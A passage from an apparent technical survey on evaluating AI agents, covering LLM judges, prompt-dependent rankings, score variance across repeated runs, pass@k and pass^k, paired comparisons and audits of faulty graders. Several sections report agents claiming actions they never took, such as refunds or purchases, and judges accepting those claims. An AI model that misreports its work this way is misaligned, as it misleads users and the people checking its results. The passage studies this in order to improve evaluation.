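The comparison somewhat disadvantages the six rival methods, because Serrao and colleagues had to adapt them all to stored tables and changed two substantially. The Spider 2.0 result, for example, covers one component of a much larger test. The annotators also worked for the company that built BADGER and saw the reference query and its table while grading, so a faulty reference could have led the experts and the grader to the same mistakes.

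The model-only version of BADGER accepted almost every correct answer but also 41% of the wrong ones, the same leniency that many other judges show. Adding the code removed most of these wrongful passes but caused more correct answers to fail. The difference in κ was 0.096, with a 95% interval from −0.066 to 0.257, so the sample of 150 answers is too small to establish that the combination agrees better with experts overall. Adding the code did raise Youden's J from 0.58 to 0.75, which makes a corrected pass rate more precise, according to the earlier formulas.

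Serrao and colleagues also argue that the combined method is more reproducible, because the code always gives the same score once the model has aligned the columns. A team can store the alignment and get the same score when it regrades an old output. But a new version of the agent produces new tables, which the model has to align again, so comparisons between versions, which matter most, still involve some randomness.

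### FLEX: a judge that sees everything

FLEX leaves the whole verdict to a language model but gives it much more information than earlier judges had. The model receives the question, the database structure, any background knowledge supplied with the question, both queries, both result tables, and detailed criteria. On the 200 queries from BIRD, FLEX's κ with the experts was 0.87, compared with 0.62 for execution accuracy.

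Earlier LLM judges had not improved on execution accuracy. One of them, LLM-SQL-Solver, had a κ of only 0.52 with GPT-4o. It compared the two queries without seeing the question, so it couldn't detect when a reference query was based on a misreading of the question. Kim and colleagues also blame vague instructions, such as asking whether there are "significant differences" between two queries.

FLEX's κ of 0.87 is not directly comparable with BADGER's 0.72, because the two studies used different questions and different experts, and the company data seem to be harder to grade. Execution accuracy had a κ of 0.62 on the academic queries, while the adapted BIRD comparison had only 0.40 on Merkle's. Serrao and colleagues didn't run FLEX on their own data, because its software accepts only the formats of two academic benchmarks. The nearest substitute is BADGER's model-only version, which had a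 κ of 0.62. It receives much of the same information as FLEX but uses a different prompt.

FLEX's scores outside the labelled sample are also somewhat doubtful. When Kim and colleagues regraded 50 systems with FLEX, scores rose by more than 2.6 points on average. The two systems that supplied the 200 queries had an average execution accuracy of 56.5% on BIRD, which FLEX raised to 62%. If the rates from the experts' verdicts hold across the benchmark, so that 79% of the matching tables and 17% of the different ones came from correct queries, the true average is 0.565 × 0.79 + 0.435 × 0.17, or about 52%. The 95% margin is roughly six points, too small to explain the ten-point gap. Either the sample was unusual or FLEX is more lenient on the rest of the benchmark.

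A newer method, *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026), relies less on the reference query. One model first decides whether the agent's query answers the question, without seeing the reference. A second model then uses the reference query as evidence to challenge that verdict. A correct query can therefore pass even if the reference is wrong or is based on a different interpretation of the question. On a set of queries with expert verdicts, the method's agreement with the experts (κ) was almost 24% higher than the next-best method's. However, it loses part of the advantage of grading against a reference, since the first model again has to judge correctness by itself.

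### Prompt sensitivity that came from the grader

The choice of grader can change both the scores and the result of a comparison. Many researchers have reported that language models are very sensitive to how a question is phrased. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this sensitivity came from the models or the graders. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks, phrased with 12 prompt templates, and graded the answers with both conventional rules and an LLM judge that had the reference answer.

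On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 appeared to range from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point with the judge. The ranking of models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

The conventional method for these questions compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options instead of grading a written answer, so a template that changed the expected format could distort the score even if the model would have written the right answer. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional grader used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either this grader or a language model. Stable grading therefore doesn't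 require a language model, as long as the rules recognise equivalent answers.

Some of the sensitivity to prompt wording was real. Hua and colleagues had people grade 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions and all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all 12 answers got the same verdict for only 52% of the questions. On the rest, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. These changes can largely cancel out in the average, so a stable overall score doesn't mean the model answers each question consistently.

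If a prompt change alters only the format of the answers, a rigid grader will report it as a regression, and the team may discard a version that is just as good as the old one.

### Memory systems whose order depends on the judge's prompt

A judge's rules about which differences between answers to tolerate can also favour one system over another. In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six memory systems, which store information from long conversations for an agent to use later. The systems answered questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations that span many sessions. The researchers scored the answers by word overlap and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The judge used three prompts that the developers of MAGMA, Nemori and SimpleMem had published with their own systems. The table shows each score, with the rank in brackets.

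| System | Word overlap | MAGMA's prompt | Nemori's prompt | SimpleMem's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori | 0.502 (1) | 0.602 (2) | 0.781 (1) | 0.649 (2) |
| MAGMA | 0.467 (2) | 0.670 (1) | 0.741 (2) | 0.665 (1) |
| MemoryOS | 0.413 (3) | 0.553 (3) | 0.589 (3) | 0.552 (3) |
| AMem | 0.116 (5) | 0.480 (4) | 0.512 (4) | 0.482 (4) |
| SimpleMem | 0.268 (4) | 0.294 (5) | 0.298 (5) | 0.289 (5) |
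| MemSkill | 0.082 (6) | 0.221 (6) | 0.220 (6) | 0.127 (6) |

Word overlap penalized AMem especially heavily, because AMem tends to give correct answers in its own words. In the researchers' examples, "2 PM" scores 0 against a reference of "14:00", while "not compatible with Mac" scores 0.86 against "compatible with Mac" because the two differ only by the word "not".

The three judge prompts agree on the last four places but not on the first. Nemori wins under its developers' prompt, and MAGMA wins under its own developers' prompt and SimpleMem's. The prompts set quite different standards:

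- MAGMA's gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Nemori's asks for a verdict of correct or wrong, tells the judge to be generous, and accepts an answer with the "same meaning or topic" as the reference.
- SimpleMem's also gives a pass or fail, and accepts rounded numbers and dates that are one or two days off.

Nemori's rule is looser than semantic equivalence because it passes answers that share a topic with the reference, and such answers can still be wrong. Switching from MAGMA's prompt to Nemori's raised Nemori's score by 18 points and MAGMA's by only 7. A likely reason is that Nemori gives more answers that are close to the reference but incomplete. SimpleMem's rule is also too loose for questions about which day something happened, because it would accept 8 May when the reference is 7 May.

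Jiang and colleagues describe the rankings as robust, which is fair for the lower places. They are less neutral about first place, since three of them also developed MAGMA. MAGMA's lead under SimpleMem's prompt is only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. The study has no expert labels for these answers, so it can't show which prompt ranks the two leading systems correctly. Experts could settle that by labelling a random sample of the answers on which the prompts disagree.

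## Repeated-run experiments on agents

Even with a perfect grader, an agent's score can change between runs of the same test cases. If the pass rate rises from 80% to 83% after a prompt change, the team therefore needs to know how often such a rise occurs when nothing has changed. The most direct way to find out is to run the unchanged agent several times.

### Why the same agent gives different results

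Results vary even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word) instead of choosing at random. The same prompt often produces different text, although this setting should make the output identical every time.

The same prompt can get different answers because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast model software picks the order according to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the model picks. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a hosted model's batches mix requests from many customers, so other people's requests can change an answer even though the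 server would produce the same output if the whole batch were repeated.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with a fixed prompt at temperature 0, alone and in four different batches. In a batch of eight, the output diverged from the solo run at token 58, but the other three batches didn't change it. A test of one prompt can't show how often this happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy at temperature 0 varied with the type and number of processors, and that calculating with 32-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation. Teams can usually make this change only if they run the model themselves.

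Small differences between runs can grow as an agent works. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes two runs in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a feature to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. The model then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

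### The spread of scores over ten runs

The same study measured how much such differences affect a benchmark score. The researchers combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands. They ran each of the six agents ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at its recommended temperature. Each run covered the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. In each task, the agent must fix a real software issue, and automated tests check the result.

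The best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst, depending on the setting. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread for any of the six agents. It also cut the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31% to 20% with one scaffold and from 34% to 19% with the other. A team that tests at temperature 0 but deploys at a higher temperature may therefore measure a much weaker agent than the one its customers use.

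When scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, two identical agents run once each will differ by at least 2 points in about 35% of comparisons, and by at least 3 points in 16%. A gain of 2 or 3 points between single runs is therefore weak evidence that an agent has improved. The researchers calculate that a team would need nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. These numbers apply to 500 tasks, and on 100 similar tasks the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points.

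*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined which parts of a run vary. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each did 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always gave the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. The sequence of tools in two runs had an average similarity of 0.87 (1 means identical), while the details passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, averaged 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word, which is another reason to grade by meaning.

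Runs were correct 90% of the time when the agent called tools in a consistent sequence and 61% when it didn't. Yagubyan therefore proposes this consistency as a label-free sign of reliability. Some of the correlation comes from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had called every required tool. An agent that makes the same mistake every time would also look perfectly reliable by this measure.

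### Separating the agent's variation from the judge's

An LLM judge adds to the variation in scores between repeated runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the standard deviation across three complete runs was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Across three gradings of the same transcripts, it was 0.95 and 0.79.

The first pair of figures includes the judge's variation, because each new run also gets a new grading. Variances add, so subtracting the judge's variance from the total gives an estimate of the agent's own. For GPT-5.4, the agent's estimated standard deviation is √(1.21² − 0.95²), or about 0.75 points. For Kimi, the subtraction gives a negative variance, an impossible result that shows three repetitions are too few. With so few, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured value. Still, the judge's inconsistency may matter as much here as the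 agent's, and regrading stored transcripts is much cheaper than running the agent again.

Scores can vary far more than this. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one agent on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The judge wrote a new list of key points for every task in each run, so the grading criteria varied between runs as well as the agent's work.

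A standard deviation of 5.4 points is surprisingly high. If results on different tasks varied independently, the true value could be at most √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points, where 0.694 is the average score. This limit would be lower if some tasks were easier than others. The excess could be chance, but something such as a slow server may also have affected many tasks in the same run. In that case, a team should spread its runs over several days, since runs made within the same hour could all share the problem.

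### A few unstable tasks, or many

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent based on the model GLM-5.1 five times on their benchmark of 16 scenarios. Each scenario has a neutral and a rude simulated user, which makes 32 test cases. The overall score is the average of five ratings from LLM judges and the pass rate on automated checks. Across the five runs, this score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points, and the automated checks accounted for 60.5% of its variance.

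| Automated checks passed in | Test cases |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 runs | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 3 |
| 2 of 5 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 4 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 15 |

Half of the cases gave mixed results, although the researchers write that the variation comes from "a small set of unstable points". More cases may be unstable, because a case with a true success rate of 55% still passes five times in a row 5% of the time.

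The overall score also hides much of the instability. Based on these counts, the pass rate on automated checks has a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs if the cases vary independently. The pass rate makes up only a sixth of the overall score, so a 6-point change in it moves the overall score by 1 point. The pass rate itself is a better measure of whether an agent completes tasks more often.

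### Intraclass correlation

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistent they are. Suppose agent A succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task, while agent B always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 80%, but only A's results change from run to run.

Mustahsan and colleagues use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to tell such agents apart. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

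ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the success probability between tasks, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. For a task with success probability p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p). Agent A has an ICC of 0 and agent B has an ICC of 1.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on questions from GAIA, a test that requires research and reasoning with tools. The table shows their results for GAIA's hardest level, along with values calculated from the AgentLens counts and from *cua-speedrun* (2026). In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 50 computer tasks five times. It solved 42 in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none.

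| Agent | Tasks | Average success | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search | GAIA, level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 with search | GAIA, level 3 | 44.2% | 0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | AgentLens, automated checks | 72.5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 tasks from OSWorld | 87.2% | 0.93 |

GPT-6 Astra behaves almost like agent B. Repeating its runs would show little except that the same six tasks fail each time, and would not show whether those tasks are too hard or have faulty graders.

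The ICC depends on the tasks as well as the agent, so values from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. For the same reason, the ICC can fall when an agent improves. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore go too far in advising teams to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. Suppose a change gives agent B a 50% chance of passing each task it used to fail. Its average rises from 80% to 90% and no task gets worse, but its ICC falls from 1 to 0.44, so a team following this advice would reject a real improvement.

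### pass@k and pass^k

Two other measures describe consistency in terms closer to what users experience. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For agent A, pass@3 is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 and pass^3 is 0.8³ = 0.512. For agent B, both are 0.80, because if it succeeds at a task once, it succeeds every time.

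pass@k suits work in which someone can recognise the successful attempt, for example by running tests on the code. pass^k suits a customer-service agent that has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. A lenient judge can inflate pass@k badly. If it passes 30% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, a task that the agent never solves has a 66% chance of at least one pass in three runs.

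In practice p is unknown, and a team estimates both measures from m runs with c successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 120 sets of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.47. Cubing the observed rate instead gives 0.51. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut overestimates on average.

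Evaluators have to calculate pass^k and pass@k for each task before averaging across tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one agent based on the model Devstral-2 had an average success rate of 63.5%. Raising that average to the fifth power would give only a 10% chance that all five runs of a task succeed. The actual figure, pass^5, was 49.1%, because the agent solved many tasks reliably. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, was 76.2%.

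The measures can also show what kind of improvement a change has brought. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training, on 507 tasks from five kinds of business, such as retail and banking support. Average success rose in all five, by 4 to 15 points. But the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. The training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, so a company that lets its agent retry each task many times would have gained little.

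### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose a team runs an agent once on 100 tasks and it solves 80. If the tasks are a random sample of the agent's future work, the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. If a second version scores about the same on 100 other tasks, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 4, or about 5.7 points, so a gap would have to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant.

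The team can do better by testing both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. A hard task then lowers both scores and has much less effect on the difference. Suppose the new version solves 85 of the 100:

| | New version solves | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version solves | 74 | 6 |
| Old version fails | 11 | 9 |

Only the 17 tasks with different results count towards the gain. With g tasks gained, l lost and n in total, the standard error of the difference is

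√( g + l − (g − l)² / n ) / n

The standard error here is 4.1 points, so the 5-point gain has a 95% interval from −3 to +13. The gain is also not significant under McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for such tables. The test statistic is (|g − l| − 1)² / (g + l), where g and l are the numbers of tasks the new version won and lost. It is 0.94 here and must exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. The new version would have needed to win at least 14 of the 17 tasks on which the two versions' results differed.

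*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For 100 tasks, this means 4 points instead of 5.7 for an unpaired difference. Matching that precision without pairing would require twice as many tasks.

The rule implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two versions' results, and the gain shrinks when the correlation is lower. Two runs of agent A give different results on 32 of 100 tasks on average with nothing changed, so pairing doesn't help. Two runs of agent B never differ, so any changed result must come from the new version.

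Some improvements are large enough to be obvious despite this variation. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents an automatic diagnosis of how a program fails. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents resolved 48.5% of 300 issues without the diagnosis and 70.9% of the same issues with it. They newly resolved about 11 issues for every one they stopped resolving. In the repeated runs, every run with the diagnosis beat every run without it. A diagnosis from a different issue brought no detectable gain, so the longer prompt alone doesn't explain the improvement.

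### More runs or more tasks

For smaller improvements, a team can run each task more often or write more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu's framework shows what each option achieves. It averages the runs of each task first and then averages the tasks. With R runs on each of n tasks, the variance of the score is

( σ_b² + σ_w² / R ) / n

More runs reduce only the second term in the brackets, while more tasks reduce both. A team usually wants to know how the agent will do on new tasks, so the first term, σ_b², limits how precise the score can be, however many runs the team adds. If the team cares only about these particular tasks, σ_b² drops out, and enough runs can make the score as precise as the team likes.

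A common mistake is to pool all the runs as if each were a separate task. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the pooled standard error is 2.5 points, while the correct one is 7.3. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula for confidence intervals that pools runs this way, although elsewhere in the paper they correctly separate the variance between tasks from the variance between runs of the same task.

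*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured on real data how far repeated runs can narrow a confidence interval. The study ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Compared with a single run, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. In general, the largest possible reduction is 1 − √ICC. These models answered in a single step at a low temperature, and agents often vary more between runs. For GLM-5.1 on AgentLens, where the ICC is 0.37, the limit is about 39%.

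Duplicating test cases has the same limit, because the copies are only further runs of the same tasks. If a team copies each of its 100 tasks four times, the usual formula, which assumes 500 independent cases, gives a standard error of 1.8 points. With an ICC of 0.5, the real standard error is 3.1 points. Rephrasing a task helps only to the extent that it changes how difficult the task is for the agent.

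Repeating runs helps much more in a paired comparison, where differences in problem difficulty largely cancel out and most of the remaining noise comes from the runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that pairing reduced the standard error of a typical difference from 6 points to 4, and also averaging over runs reduced it to between 1 and 2.

If σ_d² is the variance between tasks in how much the new version changes the success probability, and σ_w² is the same for both versions, the variance of the paired difference is

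( σ_d² + 2σ_w² / R ) / n

The table gives the standard errors for agents that average 80% and have an ICC of 0.5, assuming the effect of the change has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks.

| Design | One score | Difference, separate tasks | Difference, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 3.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
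| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Running 500 tasks once is far better than running 100 tasks five times for estimating a single score, but only slightly better for a paired comparison of two versions on the same tasks. A team with 100 good tasks can therefore learn a lot about a new version by repeating them, as long as the change affects most tasks in a similar way.

New tasks also cost more than new runs, because an expert has to write and check them. For a single score, Zhou and colleagues give the most economical number of runs per task as

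R* = √( (σ_w² / σ_b²) · (cost of a task / cost of a run) )

With an ICC of 0.5, the variance between runs of the same task equals the variance between tasks. If writing a task also costs 25 times as much as running it once, five runs per task is the best choice. Two or three runs per task on part of the gold set are enough for a rough estimate of the variances.

### New kinds of task

Tasks of the same kind tend to resemble each other, so a large gold set can still cover few kinds of work. Milletarì and Kundu's framework handles this by adding a level above tasks. It averages tasks within each kind of business and then uses those kinds, in place of tasks, as the units of analysis.

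In their comparison of the two Qwen versions, the average gain over the five kinds of business was 9.0 points. They report standard errors of 0.8 to 1.2 points for the five separate gains, which match what variation between runs alone would produce with 20 runs per task. Combining them gives a standard error of 0.5 points for the average gain, but that figure applies only to the 507 tasks in the test.

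The gains ranged from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in banking support. Treating the five kinds of business as a random sample raises the standard error to 1.7 points. With only five kinds, the 95% interval for the average gain across many new kinds of business runs from about 4 to 14 points. Both analyses show an improvement, but a company in another industry has much less reason to expect 9 points than the sample of 507 tasks would imply.

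The calculation is valid only if the tasks, or the kinds of business, are independent random draws from the work the agent will face. Gold sets rarely meet this condition, because experts choose the cases. If the experts leave out a common kind of customer request, more runs won't show how the agent handles it.

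## Audits of the graders that score agent runs

Repeated runs average out an agent's variation, but they can't correct a grader that gives the same wrong verdict every time. They only make the wrong score look more precise. Such errors are more likely when grading agents, because a grader has more to check in a run than in a written answer.

### The end state, the path and the claims

Suppose a customer asks a support agent for a refund, and the agent's last message is "I've refunded your €40." A grader can check the end state, here whether the payment database contains the refund. It can check the path, for example whether the agent confirmed that the order was eligible before paying. It can also compare each claim in the message with the tool calls and their results. The table shows three runs that end with this message.

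| Run | Eligibility check | Refund in the database | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| B | No | Yes | Fail |
| C | Yes | No | Fail |

A judge that reads only the conversation receives the same text for all three runs. If it fails them because the text contains no mention of an eligibility check, it misses the check that the agent made through a tool in run A. If it passes them, it accepts the skipped check in run B and the refund that the agent only described in run C.

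Checking the end state alone would catch run C but not run B. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for cases like run B in τ-bench, a simulation of airline and retail customer service. GPT-5 checked runs that the benchmark counted as successes against six criteria and rejected any run with a single violation, such as misstating a policy. It rejected between 27% and 78% of them. A judge that raised a false alarm on each criterion 5% of the time, independently, would reject about 26% of flawless runs, so the low end of that range is weak evidence of real violations.

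Anthropic warns against the opposite mistake, requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. A team can follow both pieces of advice by requiring only the steps its rules make compulsory, such as the eligibility check, and letting the agent choose the rest.

### What a judge misses without the transcript

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much worse a judge performs when it can't see the agent's steps. He simulated a support desk with a scripted agent that always acted correctly, then created 300 faulty runs by changing one step in each. The final reply remained identical in 200 of them. A judge based on Qwen2.5 14B, which saw only the request and the reply, flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

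The judge flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so this is not evidence of partial detection. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of correct runs that a judge flags from the share of their faulty copies that it flags. Here the result was zero, as it would be on average for any judge that receives identical text for both. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 correct runs.

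Giving the judge the transcript didn't solve the problem on its own. When the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, the difference fell from 1.00 to 0.69. Even when it checked each step, the judge rarely noticed invented promises, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. It caught one wording all 8 times and the other three wordings only once in 42 runs. These rates come from one small model, and a stronger judge may do better.

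*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found a similar weakness in larger models. It used the airline and retail tasks of τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which software checks the final state. In nearly half of the failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to tell these runs from real successes. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. The judges rated runs as more complete when the agent used confident phrases such as "successfully".

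The benchmark counts any difference from the expected state as a failure, so some of these agents may have made the refund they described but got another detail wrong. That kind of error would be harder for a judge to spot than a missing refund. A team that can query the database can use ordinary code to check whether the refund exists.

The same problem arises when an agent produces a file. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) tested a judge, AutoRubric, that read transcripts but couldn't open the agent's files. Its errors were concentrated on criteria that depended on the finished file. Overall, it still had an F1 of 0.934 on 24 runs, against 0.955 for the best verifier, which cost about five times as much. A team could save money by using the expensive verifier only for those criteria.

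### Judges tested on runs that people have labelled

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first benchmark for judges of web agents. It contains 1,302 runs by four agents on five sets of web tasks. Six experts labelled the runs for success, side effects and pointless repetition. A second annotator relabelled some of the runs and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of cases.

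The researchers tested 12 judges and the rule-based checks that come with the tasks. They reported precision, the share of runs a grader passes that experts also pass, and recall, also called sensitivity. No judge had a precision above 70%. The rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. One check failed an agent that gave the right name, Acadia National Park, in a full sentence.

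Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's own account. One agent had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after adding the right product to the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Another repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but then said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

A judge's precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If about a third of the runs were successful, the GPT-4o judge's precision of 69.8% and recall of 83.1% imply a specificity of about 0.83. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 95% for an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks. The 70% limit on precision therefore reflects the low success rates of early 2025 agents as much as the judges' errors.

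These errors could change which agent ranked first. On WebArena, one of the five sets, experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33%. The rule-based checks gave them 26% and 30%, and the GPT-4o judge gave them 50% and 53%. Both graders wrongly ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent first, although the rule-based checks were too strict and the judge was too lenient.

Two studies tested newer judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used 292 of the same runs. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), Wang, Gu and colleagues collected 931 runs by phone agents. Graduate students labelled these runs with 88.4% agreement before discussing their differences. The table includes the 205 of these runs for which the researchers also report a rule-based check.

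| Study | Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues, web | Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| *To Jev or Not to Jev*, web | Newer LLM judges | 77–89% | 35–65% |
| | Kev-4B, a typed decision model | 65.3% | 88.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, phone | Rule-based check | 98.6% | 87.2% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 93.7% | 75.6% |
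| | Qwen2.5-VL | 80.2% | 93.6% |

The newer judges of web agents wrongly passed fewer runs but marked at least a third of the successful runs as failures. This strictness may be partly due to their input. They were given no screenshots and only shortened versions of the final page and the agent's reasoning, so they may have lacked evidence that a task was complete.

In the phone study, GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL each graded 88.8% of the runs correctly, but GPT-5.2 failed many successful runs while Qwen2.5-VL passed many failed ones. Over all 931 runs, six ways of prompting five models gave accuracies from 76% to 91%. A judge's precision did not correlate with how well it ranked the agents, but its F1 and balanced accuracy correlated strongly with it. A team comparing agent versions therefore shouldn't choose a judge on precision alone.

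Wang and colleagues also examined the runs that nearly every method misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, the most common error was to rely on the last screenshot and miss that the agent had completed the task earlier. Giving this model 48 screenshots instead of the last one raised its accuracy from 83.8% to 90.8%. Qwen2.5-VL tended to accept incomplete work and to overlook conditions such as "nearest" in a request for the nearest car park.

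LLM judges can agree closely with humans on some tasks. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests how well phone agents follow a user's preferences. Its judge graded each run against a list of criteria and agreed with human verdicts on 97 of 100 runs (κ = 0.94). Only one person labelled each run, so the study can't show whether two people would have agreed as often.

### Graders that reject correct work

A rule-based check is more predictable than a judge, but it is easy to write too narrowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this problem in one of the best-known tests of coding agents. Three engineers had reviewed each of the test's 500 problems before its release in 2024. The later audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found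 serious faults in 59.4% of them.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required one specific implementation. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the task description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked fixes for two other bugs.

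The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems OpenAI selected. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model already scored 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of details it had seen in training, so further gains could reflect memory more than skill. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

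Anthropic reported the largest change in a score. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grader matched numbers too strictly, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had results that nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed, but Anthropic also gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, so the 53-point gain doesn't measure the effect of grading errors alone.

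Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a more typical figure in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, using two LLM annotators and two groups of people, who reviewed 104 of the runs. The verdict was wrong in 15.3% of the runs (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had succeeded in 10.7%, and the task was broken in 4.7%. One broken task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery data. If 10.7% of an agent's reported failures were actually successes, a reported score of 60% would be about 4 points too low.

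The researchers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs from WorkArena, where software checks specific database records, but more than a fifth of the verdicts were wrong in WebArena and AssistantBench. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), task authors and reviewers read the transcripts and output files and found that 9 of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures.

All of these audits began with failures or low scores, so they mainly found runs that had been wrongly failed. A team that reads only failed runs will always correct its score upwards, however many other runs were wrongly passed.

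### Graders that accept work nobody did

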